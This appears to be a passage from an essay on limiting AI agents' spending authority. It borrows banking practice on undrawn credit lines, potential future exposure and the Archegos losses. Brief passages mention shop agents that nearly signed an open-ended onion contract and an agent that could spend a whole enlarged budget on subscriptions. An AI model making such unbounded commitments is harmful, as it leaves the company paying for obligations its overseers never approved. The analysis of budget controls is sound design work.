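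This is a clear improvement on the $500 per-action limit, which allowed all four commitments. But the ledger is likely to record too much for some commitments and too little for others. If a bigger budget let the agent offer refunds to all 50 customers and 10 claimed them, the company would pay $400, and the other $1,600 would sit unused until the offer expired. If the component doubled in price, the supply contract would cost twice what the ledger had recorded. The company cannot expect these errors to cancel out, because the number of refund claims may be unrelated to the price of the component.

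The company could follow federal practice and adjust its records as prices change. If the component's price rose to $3 before the first delivery, the entry for the supply contract would increase from $2,400 to $3,600. This might put the agent over its budget even though it had done nothing new. The software could then refuse further commitments, but the company would still have to honour the supply contract.

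Defenders of counting can reply that the agent should never have signed a contract with an open-ended price. They would require every commitment to state a maximum and count that amount. A supply contract capped at $3 per component would count as $3,600 from the start, and the company could never owe more than that for the components. A refund offer could be limited to the first 20 claims, for a maximum of $800. Federal agencies treat letter contracts this way, and Zhu and Wang's protocol requires the same of every payment.

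I think this answers the objection about rising prices, but at a cost.

A supplier may charge more for a contract with a price cap, or refuse to offer one. A refund that only the first 20 customers can claim is worth less to the other 30, and the company has to explain the limit to them.

Counting commitments at their stated maximums also leaves much of a budget unused. With a $3 cap on the component and all 50 refunds on offer, the four commitments would take up $7,180. If the price stayed at $2, 10 customers claimed refunds and the sub-agent spent $200, the company would pay $4,080, leaving $3,100 of its budget unused. Khan measured the same effect for model calls, where his software's default method set aside four to six times the actual cost. A method that learned from earlier calls typically set aside about twice the cost. Asking the model's provider to count the tokens removed nearly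 all of the excess, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Khan could not guarantee a maximum for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on answer length does not cover.

The company could raise the agent's budget to $7,180 to make room for all four commitments. But the agent could then commit the whole $7,180 to subscriptions, and the company would have to pay all of it. To leave room for refunds that few customers will claim without also allowing that many subscriptions, the company would have to count a possible refund at less than its face value, as banks do with some of the credit they have promised. It would need a forecast to set that lower value.

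## How banks size commitments that have not been drawn

Banks already make forecasts of this kind for credit lines. A credit line is a promise to lend up to a limit whenever the borrower asks, and the borrower can repay and borrow again. If a company has borrowed $40 million on a $100 million line, the other $60 million is an undrawn commitment. The bank has largely given up the choice of whether to lend that money. An agent's unused authority resembles an undrawn line, because one party decides when to use it and another bears the consequences.

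Borrowers tend to draw on their credit lines when lending to them has become riskier. A company whose customers have stopped paying needs cash, and new lenders may turn it away, but it can still borrow on its existing line at terms agreed in better times. In *Empirical Analysis of Corporate Credit Lines*, Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2009) studied bank credit lines to Spanish companies and found that companies used more of their lines as their finances worsened. Companies that had defaulted before used less, which suggests that banks can restrain a borrower by watching it closely.

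A bank that looked only at today's balance would therefore underestimate what a failing borrower will owe. Exposure at default corrects for this by adding part of the undrawn amount:

exposure at default = drawn amount + conversion factor × undrawn amount

With a conversion factor of 40%, the company above has an exposure at default of $40 million + 0.4 × $60 million, or $64 million. The bank multiplies this by a risk weight, which reflects how likely the borrower is to cause a loss, and must hold capital of at least 8% of the result. Capital here means money from shareholders and certain long-term investors that can absorb losses. At a risk weight of 100%, the line requires $5.12 million of capital, including $1.92 million for money that the company has not borrowed.

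### The standard factors

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international standards for these calculations, and its members put those standards into their national rules. The committee's *CRE20 Standardised approach* sets five factors.

| Factor | Type of commitment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Guarantees of someone's debt; asset purchases that are certain to go ahead | Nothing further has to happen for the bank to be exposed if the customer defaults |
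| 50% | Performance bonds, bid bonds and warranties; promises to buy a borrower's notes if investors will not | Something else has to happen too, such as a builder failing to finish a job |
| 40% | Other credit lines, however long they last | The borrower may never draw |
| 20% | Letters of credit that pay for goods in transit, lasting less than a year | Selling the goods should repay the bank |
| 10% | Lines that the bank can cancel at any time without notice, or that end automatically if the borrower's credit worsens | The bank may be able to stop the borrower from drawing |

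Guarantees get a 100% factor even though most are never called. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed banking rules for the EU, explains why in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on the allocation of off-balance sheet items* (2025). The factor measures how much the bank will have at stake if the customer defaults, not how likely the bank is to pay. If the customer does default, the bank will almost certainly have to pay out on a guarantee of the customer's debt. The risk weight accounts separately for the chance of default.

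One of the EBA's examples shows how a factor can change during the life of a promise. A bank guarantees to compensate a landlord if a tenant damages a property and does not pay. While the tenant lives there, nobody knows whether the property will be damaged, so the bank counts 50% of the guarantee. If the tenant hands back a damaged property, only the tenant's ability to pay remains in doubt, so the bank counts 100%. AFME (2024), a lobby group for banks and other financial firms, objected that such changes would require close monitoring of events outside the bank, which it called "neither trivial nor defined".

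AFME won a different argument, about loan offers. EU law counts an offer as a commitment even before the customer accepts it. Banks feared that the EBA's first draft would apply a factor of 100% to some mortgage offers. AFME pointed out that a house buyer may collect offers from several banks and accept only one, so a 100% factor would make all of those banks hold capital for a single mortgage. In its final version, the EBA said banks could take into account the customer's freedom to refuse, which suggests a factor of 40%, or 10% if the bank can withdraw the offer at any time. The factor rises to 100% once the customer accepts a loan that the contract obliges them to draw.

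A factor can easily be based on the wrong evidence, as happened with card refunds. A bank that processes card payments for a shop may have to refund the shop's customers if the shop cannot. AFME wanted a factor of 10% for this risk, partly because customers successfully reverse fewer than 0.6% of card payments. But that rate comes mostly from shops that are still trading. A shop that fails may leave hundreds of paid orders undelivered, and its customers will then claim far more often. The EBA eventually dropped the example because it decided that the risk was outside the scope of its standards.

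The 40% factor replaced two older ones, 20% for lines of up to a year and 50% for longer lines. Clifford Chance's *Implementing Basel 3 final (EU, UK and US)* (2026) notes that the change ends the favourable treatment of "364-day facilities", which were just short enough to qualify for the 20% factor. A company that renews such a line every year can draw on it in a crisis much as it could on a five-year line.

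### Lines that the bank can cancel

Banks can often withdraw the unused part of an overdraft or credit card limit at any time. Under the older rules, banks using the standardised approach counted none of that unused part. The reasoning was that a bank could see a borrower getting into trouble and cancel the line before the borrower drew on it.

This requires the bank to notice the trouble first and then to act on what it has seen. The EBA lists four things that might stop it:

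- poor monitoring or slow computer systems, so that the bank cannot cancel in time;
- a wish to protect the customer's finances or the bank's relationship with the customer, even though the bank's own credit assessment supports cancelling;
- fear of how other people in the market would see the cancellation;
- the risk of a lawsuit from a borrower who loses an opportunity, or who has spent money in reliance on the line.

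A bank can have good reason not to cancel a struggling company's overdraft. Cancelling may push the company into default, and the bank then loses part of what it has already lent. The right to cancel is therefore least useful to a bank that has already lent the borrower a lot.

Under the EBA's draft, a bank that finds itself constrained by any of the four must ignore its right to cancel when it chooses a factor. For an ordinary credit line, the factor is then 40% instead of 10%. On $100 million of unused overdrafts with a 100% risk weight, the old factor of 0% required no capital, 10% requires $800,000 and 40% would require $3.2 million.

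AFME replied that no bank could prove that these constraints were absent. Any cancellation might upset somebody or lead to a lawsuit, so AFME wanted the EBA to remove the last two items. It also argued that the Basel Committee had chosen 10% over 0% to cover such risks, so raising the factor again would count them twice. This is a fair criticism of a rule that would treat every conceivable lawsuit as a constraint, but it is less persuasive for a bank whose records show that it rarely cancels lines in time. Under the Basel standard, national supervisors should consider a factor above 10% where something restricts cancellation in practice. The EBA kept all four items but left each bank to work out how to assess them. According to the EBA's web page, its *Regulatory Technical Standards on the allocation of off-balance sheet items* are with the European Commission and do not yet apply.

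The EU, the UK and the US are introducing the 10% factor at different speeds:

| | Status in 2026 | Factor for cancellable lines |
|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025, with a long transition | 0% until the end of 2029, then 2.5% in 2030, 5% in 2031, 7.5% in 2032 and 10% from 2033 |
| UK | Final rules published; in force from 1 January 2027 | 10% |
| US | Proposed in March 2026; no start date yet | 10% |

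Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote on the final US rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

The American proposal would go further than the European rules by counting an arrangement as a cancellable commitment even if the bank never promised to lend, provided the two sides had agreed the terms of future loans. EU law exempts some such arrangements for companies that the bank monitors closely. An arrangement qualifies only if the bank charges no fee, makes the company apply for every loan, keeps full authority to refuse, and can check the company's credit just before deciding. The law firm Duane Morris (2026) attributes the proposed 10% factor to US regulators' view that risk management and customer relationships can make a bank unwilling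 to cancel. *US regulators throw banks a curveball on committed credit lines* (2026) reports that this factor surprised the largest US banks, and names credit cards and lending to investment funds among the businesses it would affect.

### Estimating a factor from past defaults

Some banks may estimate their own factors from borrowers that have already defaulted. For each one, the bank looks up the balance and the limit at an earlier date and calculates how much of the unused amount the borrower went on to draw:

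conversion factor = (drawn at default − drawn earlier) ÷ (limit earlier − drawn earlier)

Suppose a borrower with a $100 limit had drawn $40 a year before default and $85 at default. In that year it drew $45 of the remaining $60, so its factor is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. The standard 40% factor would have predicted a balance of $64, which is $21 too low.

One borrower's factor is a poor guide to another's, so the bank averages the factors of many similar borrowers and applies the average to lines that are open today. If the average were 75%, the bank would expect a customer with a $200 limit and $150 drawn to owe $150 + 0.75 × $50, or $187.50, if the customer defaulted within a year.

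A bank may tell a customer that the limit is $100 but allow its staff to let the balance reach $120. EU law uses the higher, "unadvised" limit in this formula. The borrower in the example would then have had $80 available, and its factor would fall to 45 ÷ 80, or 56%. The prediction for that borrower stays the same, because the lower factor applies to a larger undrawn amount, but a bank that estimated the factor with one limit and applied it to the other would get the wrong prediction.

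If the earlier date is only a month before default, the bank may miss most of the increase, because a troubled company may have drawn nearly everything by then. The Basel Committee requires banks that use their own estimates to set the date at 12 months before default.

The formula gives unreliable results for borrowers that were already close to their limit, because it divides by the undrawn amount, which is very small. A company that had drawn $99 of its $100 a year before default, and owed $103 at default after interest and fees, has a factor of 4 ÷ 1, or 400%. Another that had drawn $95 and repaid $10 before defaulting has a factor of −10 ÷ 5, or −200%. Such extreme factors are a poor guide to how borrowers behave, but a few of them can dominate an average. Bankers call the range close to the limit the region of instability.

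The Basel Committee's data requirements oblige banks to keep these cases from distorting their estimates. A bank can divide the balance at default by the whole limit, which never gets close to zero. By this measure, the two companies owed 103% and 85% of their limits, and the bank can safely average those figures. Alternatively, it can model the balance at default directly, without a conversion factor.

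A separate dispute concerns negative factors, which arise when a borrower repays part of its debt before defaulting, perhaps because the bank has cut its limit. EU law requires banks to replace each negative factor with zero when they estimate risk. For three borrowers with factors of 75%, 20% and −50%, this raises the average from 15% to 32%. AFME (2025) calls this requirement the most fundamental challenge in the latest estimation rules. It stops one borrower's repayments from cancelling out another's new drawing, but banks also get no credit for persuading borrowers to pay down their debts before they default.

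The Basel requirements call for at least seven years of data on loans to companies, ideally covering a full economic cycle, and at least five years on retail loans. Each default counts equally in the average, so years with many defaults carry more weight than years with few. Banks must use a higher estimate if borrowers draw more in downturns, and must add a margin for likely errors. They must also record the full amount a borrower owed, including interest and anything above the limit, and be able to monitor outstanding balances daily.

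EU practice may become more detailed. In 2025 the EBA consulted on draft guidelines for these estimates. According to Management Solutions' *Guidelines on the methodology for estimating and applying CCFs under CRR* (2025), the draft covers past drawdowns, economic downturns, poor data and expert judgment. Iason (2026), a consultancy, lists incomplete cases, repeated defaults and the region of instability among its subjects.

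Even a bank with good data can use its own factors only in limited circumstances. The Basel Committee's *CRE32 IRB approach* allows them for companies' revolving lines, which let the borrower repay and borrow again, but not for commitments that carry a standard factor of 100%. The bank's estimate of its exposure also can't be lower than the drawn amount plus half of what the standard factor would add. For the line with $40 drawn and $60 undrawn, and a standard factor of 40%, the minimum is 40 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 60, or $52, however rarely the bank's past borrowers drew before default. For lending to companies, the EU and the UK allow banks' own estimates only for some smaller companies and some specialised lending, and Clifford Chance finds that neither the current nor the proposed US rules allow them.

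Banks using standard factors can sometimes apply them to less than the full unused limit. For example, if a contract ties borrowing to a company's reported cash flow, the company may be able to draw only $30 of an unused $60. The bank may then apply the factor to the $30, but only if it monitors the line well enough to enforce the restriction.

### What happened in 2008 and March 2020

The estimates above come from borrowers that defaulted. In a crisis, many borrowers draw on their credit lines without defaulting, and a bank has to find cash for all those draws at once.

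After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, US banks' business loans grew by roughly $100 billion in a few weeks because companies were drawing on existing credit lines. Some economists took the growth as a sign that banks were still lending freely, but Ivashina and Scharfstein (2010), in *Bank Lending During the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that new loans to large borrowers fell by 47% between the third and fourth quarters of that year. Banks that had shared more credit lines with Lehman cut new lending by more. They were more exposed to drawdowns, because companies that could no longer rely on Lehman had reason to draw on the other banks that shared their credit lines.

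Companies do some of this drawing because they fear their banks will restrict access later. Campello, Graham and Harvey surveyed 1,050 chief financial officers in the US, Europe and Asia in December 2008 for *The Real Effects of Financial Constraints* (2010). Companies that had trouble getting credit drew more heavily on their lines for this reason. A bank's power to cancel can therefore increase drawing if borrowers think the bank is about to use it.

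The increase in March 2020 was much bigger. As the pandemic closed businesses, US banks' commercial and industrial loans grew by nearly half a trillion dollars in about three weeks. Li, Strahan and Zhang (2020), in *Banks as Lenders of First Resort*, describe it as the largest increase in demand for cash that banks had ever faced, and find that it fell mainly on the largest banks, which serve the largest companies. Banks could meet the demand because they entered the crisis with strong capital and because depositors and the Federal Reserve were supplying them with money. In 2008, many of the banks' own short-term lenders had been withdrawing their money.

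*Bank Liquidity Provision Across the Firm Size Distribution* (Chodorow-Reich, Darmouni, Luck and colleagues, 2022) uses loan-level data that large US banks report to the Federal Reserve. It finds that large companies drew heavily on their credit lines in early 2020 while small ones did not, even when the pandemic had hit their businesses in similar ways. The small companies' credit lines had shorter terms and they had pledged more collateral, which gave their banks more say over whether they could draw. This is some of the best evidence that a bank's discretion reduces drawing. It also suggests that using one factor for all cancellable lines is too blunt, since a bank may find it much easier to refuse a small company than a large one.

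Neither episode gives a conversion factor directly. Most companies that drew in March 2020 did not default, so their drawings would not appear in a bank's default data. A bank that relied on that data alone could have held enough capital for its eventual losses and still run out of cash.

### How much customers will draw in 30 days

The Basel Committee has a separate standard for cash, the liquidity coverage ratio. A bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets, such as government bonds, to survive 30 days of severe stress:

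liquid assets ÷ expected net cash outflows over 30 days ≥ 100%

The outflows include a fixed share of undrawn commitments, which the standard assumes customers will draw within the 30 days. The share depends on the type of customer and the purpose of the line. A liquidity facility is a backup line for a customer that normally borrows from investors, in case those investors suddenly refuse to lend again. Other lines count as credit facilities.

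| Customer | Credit facility | Liquidity facility |
|---|---|---|
| Households and small businesses | 5% | 5% |
| Non-financial companies and public bodies | 10% | 30% |
| Supervised banks | 40% | 40% |
| Other financial firms, such as insurers | 40% | 100% |
| Other legal entities, such as vehicles set up to hold assets | 100% | 100% |

These rates cover lines that the bank has committed to keep open. For lines that it can cancel unconditionally, national supervisors set the rate.

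A 10% outflow rate and a 40% conversion factor can both be reasonable for the same company. The conversion factor is higher because it applies to a borrower that has defaulted, after perhaps a year of growing trouble. The outflow rate applies to all the bank's corporate borrowers during one bad month, when most will draw little or nothing. For a vehicle that depends on investors to renew its debt every few weeks, the outflow rate is the higher of the two. If investors stop lending, the vehicle may need its whole backup line within days, whether or not it ever defaults.

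Regulators also limit how much a bank can lend to one customer or group of connected customers, so that a single failure cannot bring the bank down. Banks generally count the whole undrawn amount towards these limits. Clifford Chance notes that conversion factors do not apply to the limits in the EU, the UK or the US. The EU and the UK exempt a cancellable line if its contract forbids any drawing that would take the customer over the limit.

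A $60 million undrawn credit line to a manufacturer therefore produces three different figures:

| What the bank is working out | Share counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for losses if the manufacturer defaults | 40% | $24 million |
| Cash it may need within 30 days | 10% | $6 million |
| Whether it has promised too much to one customer | 100% | $60 million |

The first two figures are based on averages over many customers. If some draw more than expected, others will usually draw less, except when a crisis makes them all draw at the same time. A limit on one customer cannot be based on an average, because that customer may draw the full $60 million.

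## How banks estimate potential future exposure

A credit line has a limit, so the bank knows the most a borrower can draw. Many other contracts, such as the onion deal that Anthropic's shop agents nearly made, have no such limit. Banks sign many similar contracts, called derivatives, in which the amount due depends on market prices. A bank has to worry about what it might owe, as the shop would have, and also about what its counterparty (the other party to the contract) might owe, because a counterparty that loses heavily may be unable to pay.

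In a simple interest rate swap, for example, a bank agrees to pay a customer 4% a year on $10 million for ten years, and the customer agrees to pay the bank the market interest rate on the same sum. The $10 million is used only to calculate the payments, and neither side lends it to the other. If 4% is the going fixed rate for a ten-year swap, the swap is worth zero to both sides on the day they sign it.

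Suppose that a year later the going price for the remaining nine years is 5%. The bank can now expect to receive $500,000 a year and pay $400,000. A gain of $100,000 a year for nine years, discounted at 5%, is worth about $711,000. If the customer went bankrupt then, the bank would lose the swap, and a new partner would charge about $711,000 to take over on the same terms. If the going price had fallen to 3% instead, the swap would be worth about −$779,000 to the bank.

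Hedging does not remove this problem. The bank may have signed an opposite swap with another bank, so that it neither gains nor loses when rates move. When rates rise, the bank owes the other bank about as much as its customer owes it, and it must still pay the other bank if the customer fails.

The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk overview* contrasts swaps with loans, where only the lender can lose from the other side's default. Either side of a swap can lose, depending on which side the contract favours at the time. The bank does not gain if the customer defaults while the bank is losing on the swap, because it generally still has to pay what it owes. Its current exposure is therefore the swap's value to the bank if positive, and zero otherwise. Potential future exposure is how large this amount could become by a later date. On the day of signing, the current exposure on this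 swap is zero, but the potential future exposure may be more than $1 million.

### Simulating what a customer could owe

Most banks estimate potential future exposure by simulation, according to the Basel Committee's *Guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024).

1. The bank generates thousands of possible paths for interest rates, share prices and whatever else affects its contracts, usually up to the date when the last contract ends.
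2. It works out what each contract with the customer would be worth at each date on each path.
3. It adds up the contracts that a netting agreement covers, so that its losses on some offset its gains on others.
4. It subtracts the collateral it would hold, meaning cash or securities that the customer has handed over as protection.
5. It replaces any negative result with zero.
6. For each date, it calculates the average across all the paths and a high percentile, typically the 95th or 99th.

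Here are the results for one date and only five paths, in thousands of dollars. The customer has two contracts with the bank and has handed over $100,000 in collateral.

| Path | Contract A | Contract B | Net value | After collateral | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | −200 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 300 | −100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 70 | −30 | 0 |
| 4 | −250 | 150 | −100 | −200 | 0 |
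| 5 | −600 | 300 | −300 | −400 | 0 |

The average exposure is $100,000. Without the collateral it would be $154,000. With neither collateral nor netting it would be $304,000, because the bank would have to pay in full on its losing contract while the bankrupt customer failed to pay on the other. With thousands of paths, the bank could also find the 95th percentile, the exposure that only one path in 20 exceeds.

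A bank can count on netting only if courts will enforce it. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach to counterparty credit risk* requires a netting contract to combine all the transactions it covers into a single legal obligation, so that one side owes the other only the net sum after a default. The bank needs written legal opinions that courts would uphold this arrangement in the customer's country and under the laws that govern the contracts, and it must keep those opinions under review. If any relevant national supervisor doubts that the netting is enforceable, the bank has to treat each transaction separately.

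The simulation also has to account for collateral, which comes in two forms. Variation margin follows the value of the contracts. If a swap gains $50,000 in value for the bank overnight, the customer hands over $50,000. Initial margin is an extra deposit to protect the bank if prices move after the customer stops paying, while the bank is selling or replacing the contracts. The margin period of risk is the time from the last exchange of collateral until the bank has finished selling or replacing them. For a customer that exchanges variation margin every day, the simulation mostly has to estimate how far prices could move during that period, which may be only a couple of weeks.

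### The exposure profile and the limit

The results plotted against time form an exposure profile. A rough calculation for the ten-year swap shows the profile's typical shape. In this example, rates are as likely to rise as to fall, and the standard deviation of the change is one percentage point after a year and grows with the square root of time. If the bank holds no collateral and ignores discounting, its exposure on each path is $10 million × the rise in rates × the years left.

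| Years after signing | Years left | Average exposure | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 9 | $0.36 million | $1.48 million |
| 3 | 7 | $0.48 million | $1.99 million |
| 5 | 5 | $0.45 million | $1.84 million |
| 7 | 3 | $0.32 million | $1.31 million |
| 9 | 1 | $0.12 million | $0.49 million |
| 10 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The exposure rises at first because rates have more time to move, then falls because fewer payments remain. Under these assumptions, it peaks a third of the way through. The exposure on a contract with one payment at the end, like the onion deal, instead keeps growing until the day of payment.

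A bank can limit a customer's exposure by setting the highest value that the 95th percentile is allowed to reach on any date. With a limit of $2.5 million, the bank could sign this swap, since the peak is about $2 million. A second swap on the same terms would raise the peak to about $4 million, so the bank should refuse it or ask for collateral. But if the second swap went in the opposite direction and a netting agreement covered both, it would cancel most of the exposure on the first. Adding up the sizes of the contracts would give $20 million whichever direction the second swap went.

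The limit should depend on the customer's credit quality, how much the customer reveals about its finances and how quickly the bank could get out of the contracts after a default. The Basel Committee wants people outside the business unit that deals with the customer to set the limits. Banks should check exposures against the limits at least daily, and should be able to estimate whether a large new trade would cause a breach before agreeing to it. A customer can still go over its limit without a new trade if prices move. The disclosure rules in the Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2020) also require banks to publish how they set these limits.

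One simulated path in 20 has an exposure above the 95th percentile, and the percentile does not show how far above. Some banks instead use expected shortfall, which is the average exposure on those paths. Both figures depend on the model that generated the paths. If a bank bases its model on a few calm years, large price movements will be too rare in its simulations.

### The Basel formula

A bank needs its supervisor's approval to calculate its capital requirement with its own simulations. Other banks must use a standard formula, which the Basel Committee's *The standardised approach for measuring counterparty credit risk exposures* (2014) introduced to replace two older methods. Critics had complained that those methods did not distinguish between customers that exchange variation margin and customers that do not, and that they underestimated how far prices move in a crisis. The new formula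 is:

exposure at default = 1.4 × (replacement cost + potential future exposure)

For customers that do not exchange variation margin, replacement cost is the current exposure after collateral:

replacement cost = value of the contracts − collateral held, or zero if that is negative

The other part allows for increases in exposure over the next year:

potential future exposure = multiplier × add-on

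For a single interest rate swap, the add-on is:

add-on = size of the contract × duration × maturity factor × supervisory factor

- **Duration** reflects how strongly the value of the swap responds to interest rates. For a swap with T years left, the rules set it at (1 − e^(−0.05 × T)) ÷ 0.05, which is 7.87 for ten years.
- The **maturity factor** is 1 if the swap has at least a year left. For shorter contracts without variation margin, it is the square root of the remaining time in years, with a minimum of ten business days.
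- The **supervisory factor** reflects how much the underlying price tends to move. For interest rates it is 0.5%, so the add-on is roughly what the bank would gain on the swap if rates rose by half a percentage point.

The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* includes a ten-year, $10 million swap in which the bank pays the fixed rate, like the one above. The swap's add-on is $10 million × 7.87 × 1 × 0.5%, or about $393,000. If the swap is worth nothing today and the bank holds no collateral, the replacement cost is zero and the multiplier is 1. The exposure at default is 1.4 × $393,000, or about $551,000.

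The multiplier lowers the add-on when the bank is losing on the contracts or holds more collateral than they are worth, since prices would then have to move further before the customer owed the bank anything:

multiplier = 0.05 + 0.95 × e^((value − collateral) ÷ (1.9 × add-on)), or 1 if that is smaller

The multiplier never falls below 0.05, so a bank cannot reduce its potential future exposure to zero by taking more collateral. The next table shows the formula applied to the swap on the day of signing and a year later.

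| | Value to the bank | Replacement cost | Add-on | Multiplier | Exposure at default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of signing | $0 | $0 | $393,000 | 1 | $551,000 |
| A year later, at 5% | $711,000 | $711,000 | $362,000 | 1 | $1,502,000 |
| A year later, at 3% | −$779,000 | $0 | $362,000 | 0.36 | $181,000 |

If the customer exchanged variation margin daily, the formula would use a shorter time horizon. With a margin period of risk of ten business days, the maturity factor would be 1.5 × √(10 ÷ 250), or 0.3. The exposure at default on the day of signing would then be about $165,000, if the customer had to cover every change in value, however small.

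The formula also recognises some offsetting between contracts. In the guidance, the ten-year swap is worth $30,000 to the bank and would have an exposure at default of about $593,000 on its own. The bank has two more contracts with the same customer: a four-year dollar swap in the opposite direction, worth −$20,000, and an option on a euro swap, worth $50,000. The four-year swap offsets part of the add-on for the ten-year swap, but the euro option does not, because it depends on a different currency's interest rates. Together, the three contracts have a replacement cost of $60,000 and an exposure at default of about $569,000, which is less than for the ten-year swap alone.

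For other types of contract, the supervisory factor is 4% for foreign exchange, 18% for most commodities, 20% for stock indices, 32% for single shares and 40% for electricity. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 0.5% for interest rates, because their calculation doesn't include duration. Banks cannot replace these factors with their own estimates, so the shares of a steady utility and a volatile start-up both get 32%. The Basel Committee accepted this loss of accuracy to keep the calculation simple and consistent between countries.

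One part of the formula is called potential future exposure, but it is much lower than the high percentile that banks use for limits. The Basel Committee based the supervisory factors on average exposure over a year. In the rough profile above, the 95th percentile after one year was $1.48 million, almost four times the formula's add-on for the same swap.

The factor of 1.4 adds 40% as a rough allowance for model errors and for the weaknesses of an average. The committee took it from its rules for banks that use their own models. Average exposures should predict a bank's losses closely if it has thousands of small customers whose defaults are unrelated to market prices. But real banks may have a few very large customers, and a single market movement can increase what many customers owe at once. Customers may also be more likely to default when they owe the most. The 40% is the same for every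 customer, so it can be far too small for one whose debt grows for the same reason that it gets into financial trouble.

### Wrong-way risk

Wrong-way risk is the tendency of an exposure to grow when a loss on it becomes more likely. For example, an oil producer might agree to pay a bank whenever the price of oil falls. A lower price would increase what the producer owed and reduce the income it had to pay with. An airline with the same contract would be a safer customer because cheap fuel would help its business when it had to pay.

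In the five-path table, if the customer is equally likely to default on every path, the bank can expect it to owe $100,000 at default, the average of the five exposures. If the customer would default only on path 1, it would owe $400,000. A simulation that does not link defaults to market prices would give $100,000 in both cases, because the market paths and the value of the contracts are the same.

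Bankers distinguish between general wrong-way risk, which comes from broad conditions such as the oil price or a recession, and specific wrong-way risk, which comes from a direct connection between the customer and the contract. For example, the risk is specific when a company hands over its own shares as collateral, because the shares will lose most of their value when the company fails. The Basel Committee suggests that banks also consider treating the risk as specific when the customer has no legal connection to the contract but depends heavily on its performance.

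When an investment fund has bought shares with borrowed money and the shares fall, it owes its bank more and has less money to pay with. It may then have to sell shares, which pushes the price down further and reduces what the bank can recover by selling them. Archegos Capital Management failed in this way in March 2021.

### Archegos

Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It bet on the share prices of a few companies, mostly through swaps with Credit Suisse and other banks. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a special committee of the bank's board, illustrates these swaps with a client who deposits $5,000 as initial margin on $25,000 of a company's shares. The client pays the bank interest and any fall in the shares' value, and the bank pays the client any rise. The bank buys $25,000 of the shares to cover what it would owe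 the client if they rise.

The bank is then safe as long as the client pays. If the shares fall to $18,000 and the client cannot pay the $7,000 it owes, the bank keeps the $5,000 deposit and loses the other $2,000. The bank loses more if the price drops further while it sells its shares.

Until 2019, Archegos's initial margin on its swaps with Credit Suisse averaged 20%, and those swaps had never breached the bank's limit on potential exposure. That year, Archegos asked for a lower rate, pointing out that another bank charged less, and Credit Suisse agreed to 7.5%. The swaps were then mostly bets that shares would fall, and they partly offset the shares Archegos held in another account at the bank. Credit Suisse was also reassured by its right to change the margin at its discretion and to end the swaps on any day. In 2020 Archegos switched its swaps to bets on rising prices, so the two accounts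 no longer offset each other, but the bank did not restore the old rate.

Credit Suisse also let the margin shrink as a share of the position. It fixed the margin in dollars when each swap began, and Archegos's swaps typically ran for two years without a reset. If Archegos deposited $7.5 million on $100 million of shares and the shares doubled in price, the deposit would cover only 3.75% of the new value. Credit Suisse would also have to pay out the $100 million gain whenever Archegos asked for it. By September 2020, the average margin on the swaps was 5.9%.

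Credit Suisse measured potential exposure at the 95th percentile. It also estimated what it would lose in scenarios such as a severe stock market crash. Archegos far exceeded the bank's limits on both measures.

| Date in 2020 | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Potential exposure | over $200 million | $20 million |
| 16 July | Severe crash | over $600 million | $250 million |
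| 22 July | Severe crash | $828 million | $250 million |
| August | Potential exposure | just under $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September | "Bad Week" | nearly $500 million | $250 million |

The last row uses a milder scenario because the business side of the bank argued for one, saying that Archegos held easily sold shares in large companies and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The risk department agreed, but Archegos still breached the limit. In early 2021 the bank cut Archegos's credit rating. Under the bank's own guidance, the new rating meant a potential exposure limit of at most $10 million, but the bank raised the limit to $50 million and doubled the scenario limit to $500 million.

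In February 2021, Credit Suisse staff calculated that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion if its swaps followed the same margin rules as its ordinary share account, where margin adjusted to changes in the portfolio. The head of the business's own risk team had an analyst draft gentler rules that would require about $1.3 billion. Archegos did not respond to the proposal, but it agreed to add $500 million of margin, most of which it already had at the bank. Between 11 and 19 March, while staff were still asking for a response, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion that it was entitled to withdraw because its shares had risen.

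The shares began to fall on 22 March. Three days later, Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion, and Archegos said other banks' demands had used up its cash. It told its banks it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. It defaulted on 26 March, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

The measures were partly to blame. The Basel Committee says forecasts of potential future exposure to Archegos were less than a tenth of the actual losses. The models did not allow for how far prices would fall when banks had to sell such large holdings. For one broker, the forecast showed no shortfall of variation margin, but the actual shortfall was over $1 billion. Such models generally assume that a customer keeps paying variation margin until it defaults for some other reason, but Archegos defaulted because it could not pay a margin call after a sudden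 fall in prices.

Credit Suisse's scenarios had a different flaw. They applied similar shocks across the whole market, so a bet against a stock index appeared to protect Archegos from losses on its stock positions. The bank encouraged Archegos to add such bets to reduce its estimated losses, but the bets offered little protection when a few of its largest positions fell much further than the market.

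Better measures might not have saved the bank, because its staff were already ignoring large breaches. The August figure was more than 26 times the limit, and the bank had seven months to respond. Staff had come to doubt the potential exposure figures for all clients after the calculation changed in January 2020, so they gave the breaches little weight. They considered the scenario results more useful, but did not act firmly on those either. Credit Suisse's committee concluded that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous", and that the business did not use its right to demand more margin because it feared losing the client.

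The two failures were connected, because doubts about the measure gave staff a reason to let the breaches continue. A more accurate model would have removed that excuse but would not have forced anyone to demand more margin. A rule that automatically blocked new swaps while Archegos was over its limit would have helped more, even with the figures the bank had. The rule would not have been enough alone, because Archegos's existing swaps grew as the underlying shares rose.

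### What the Basel Committee changed

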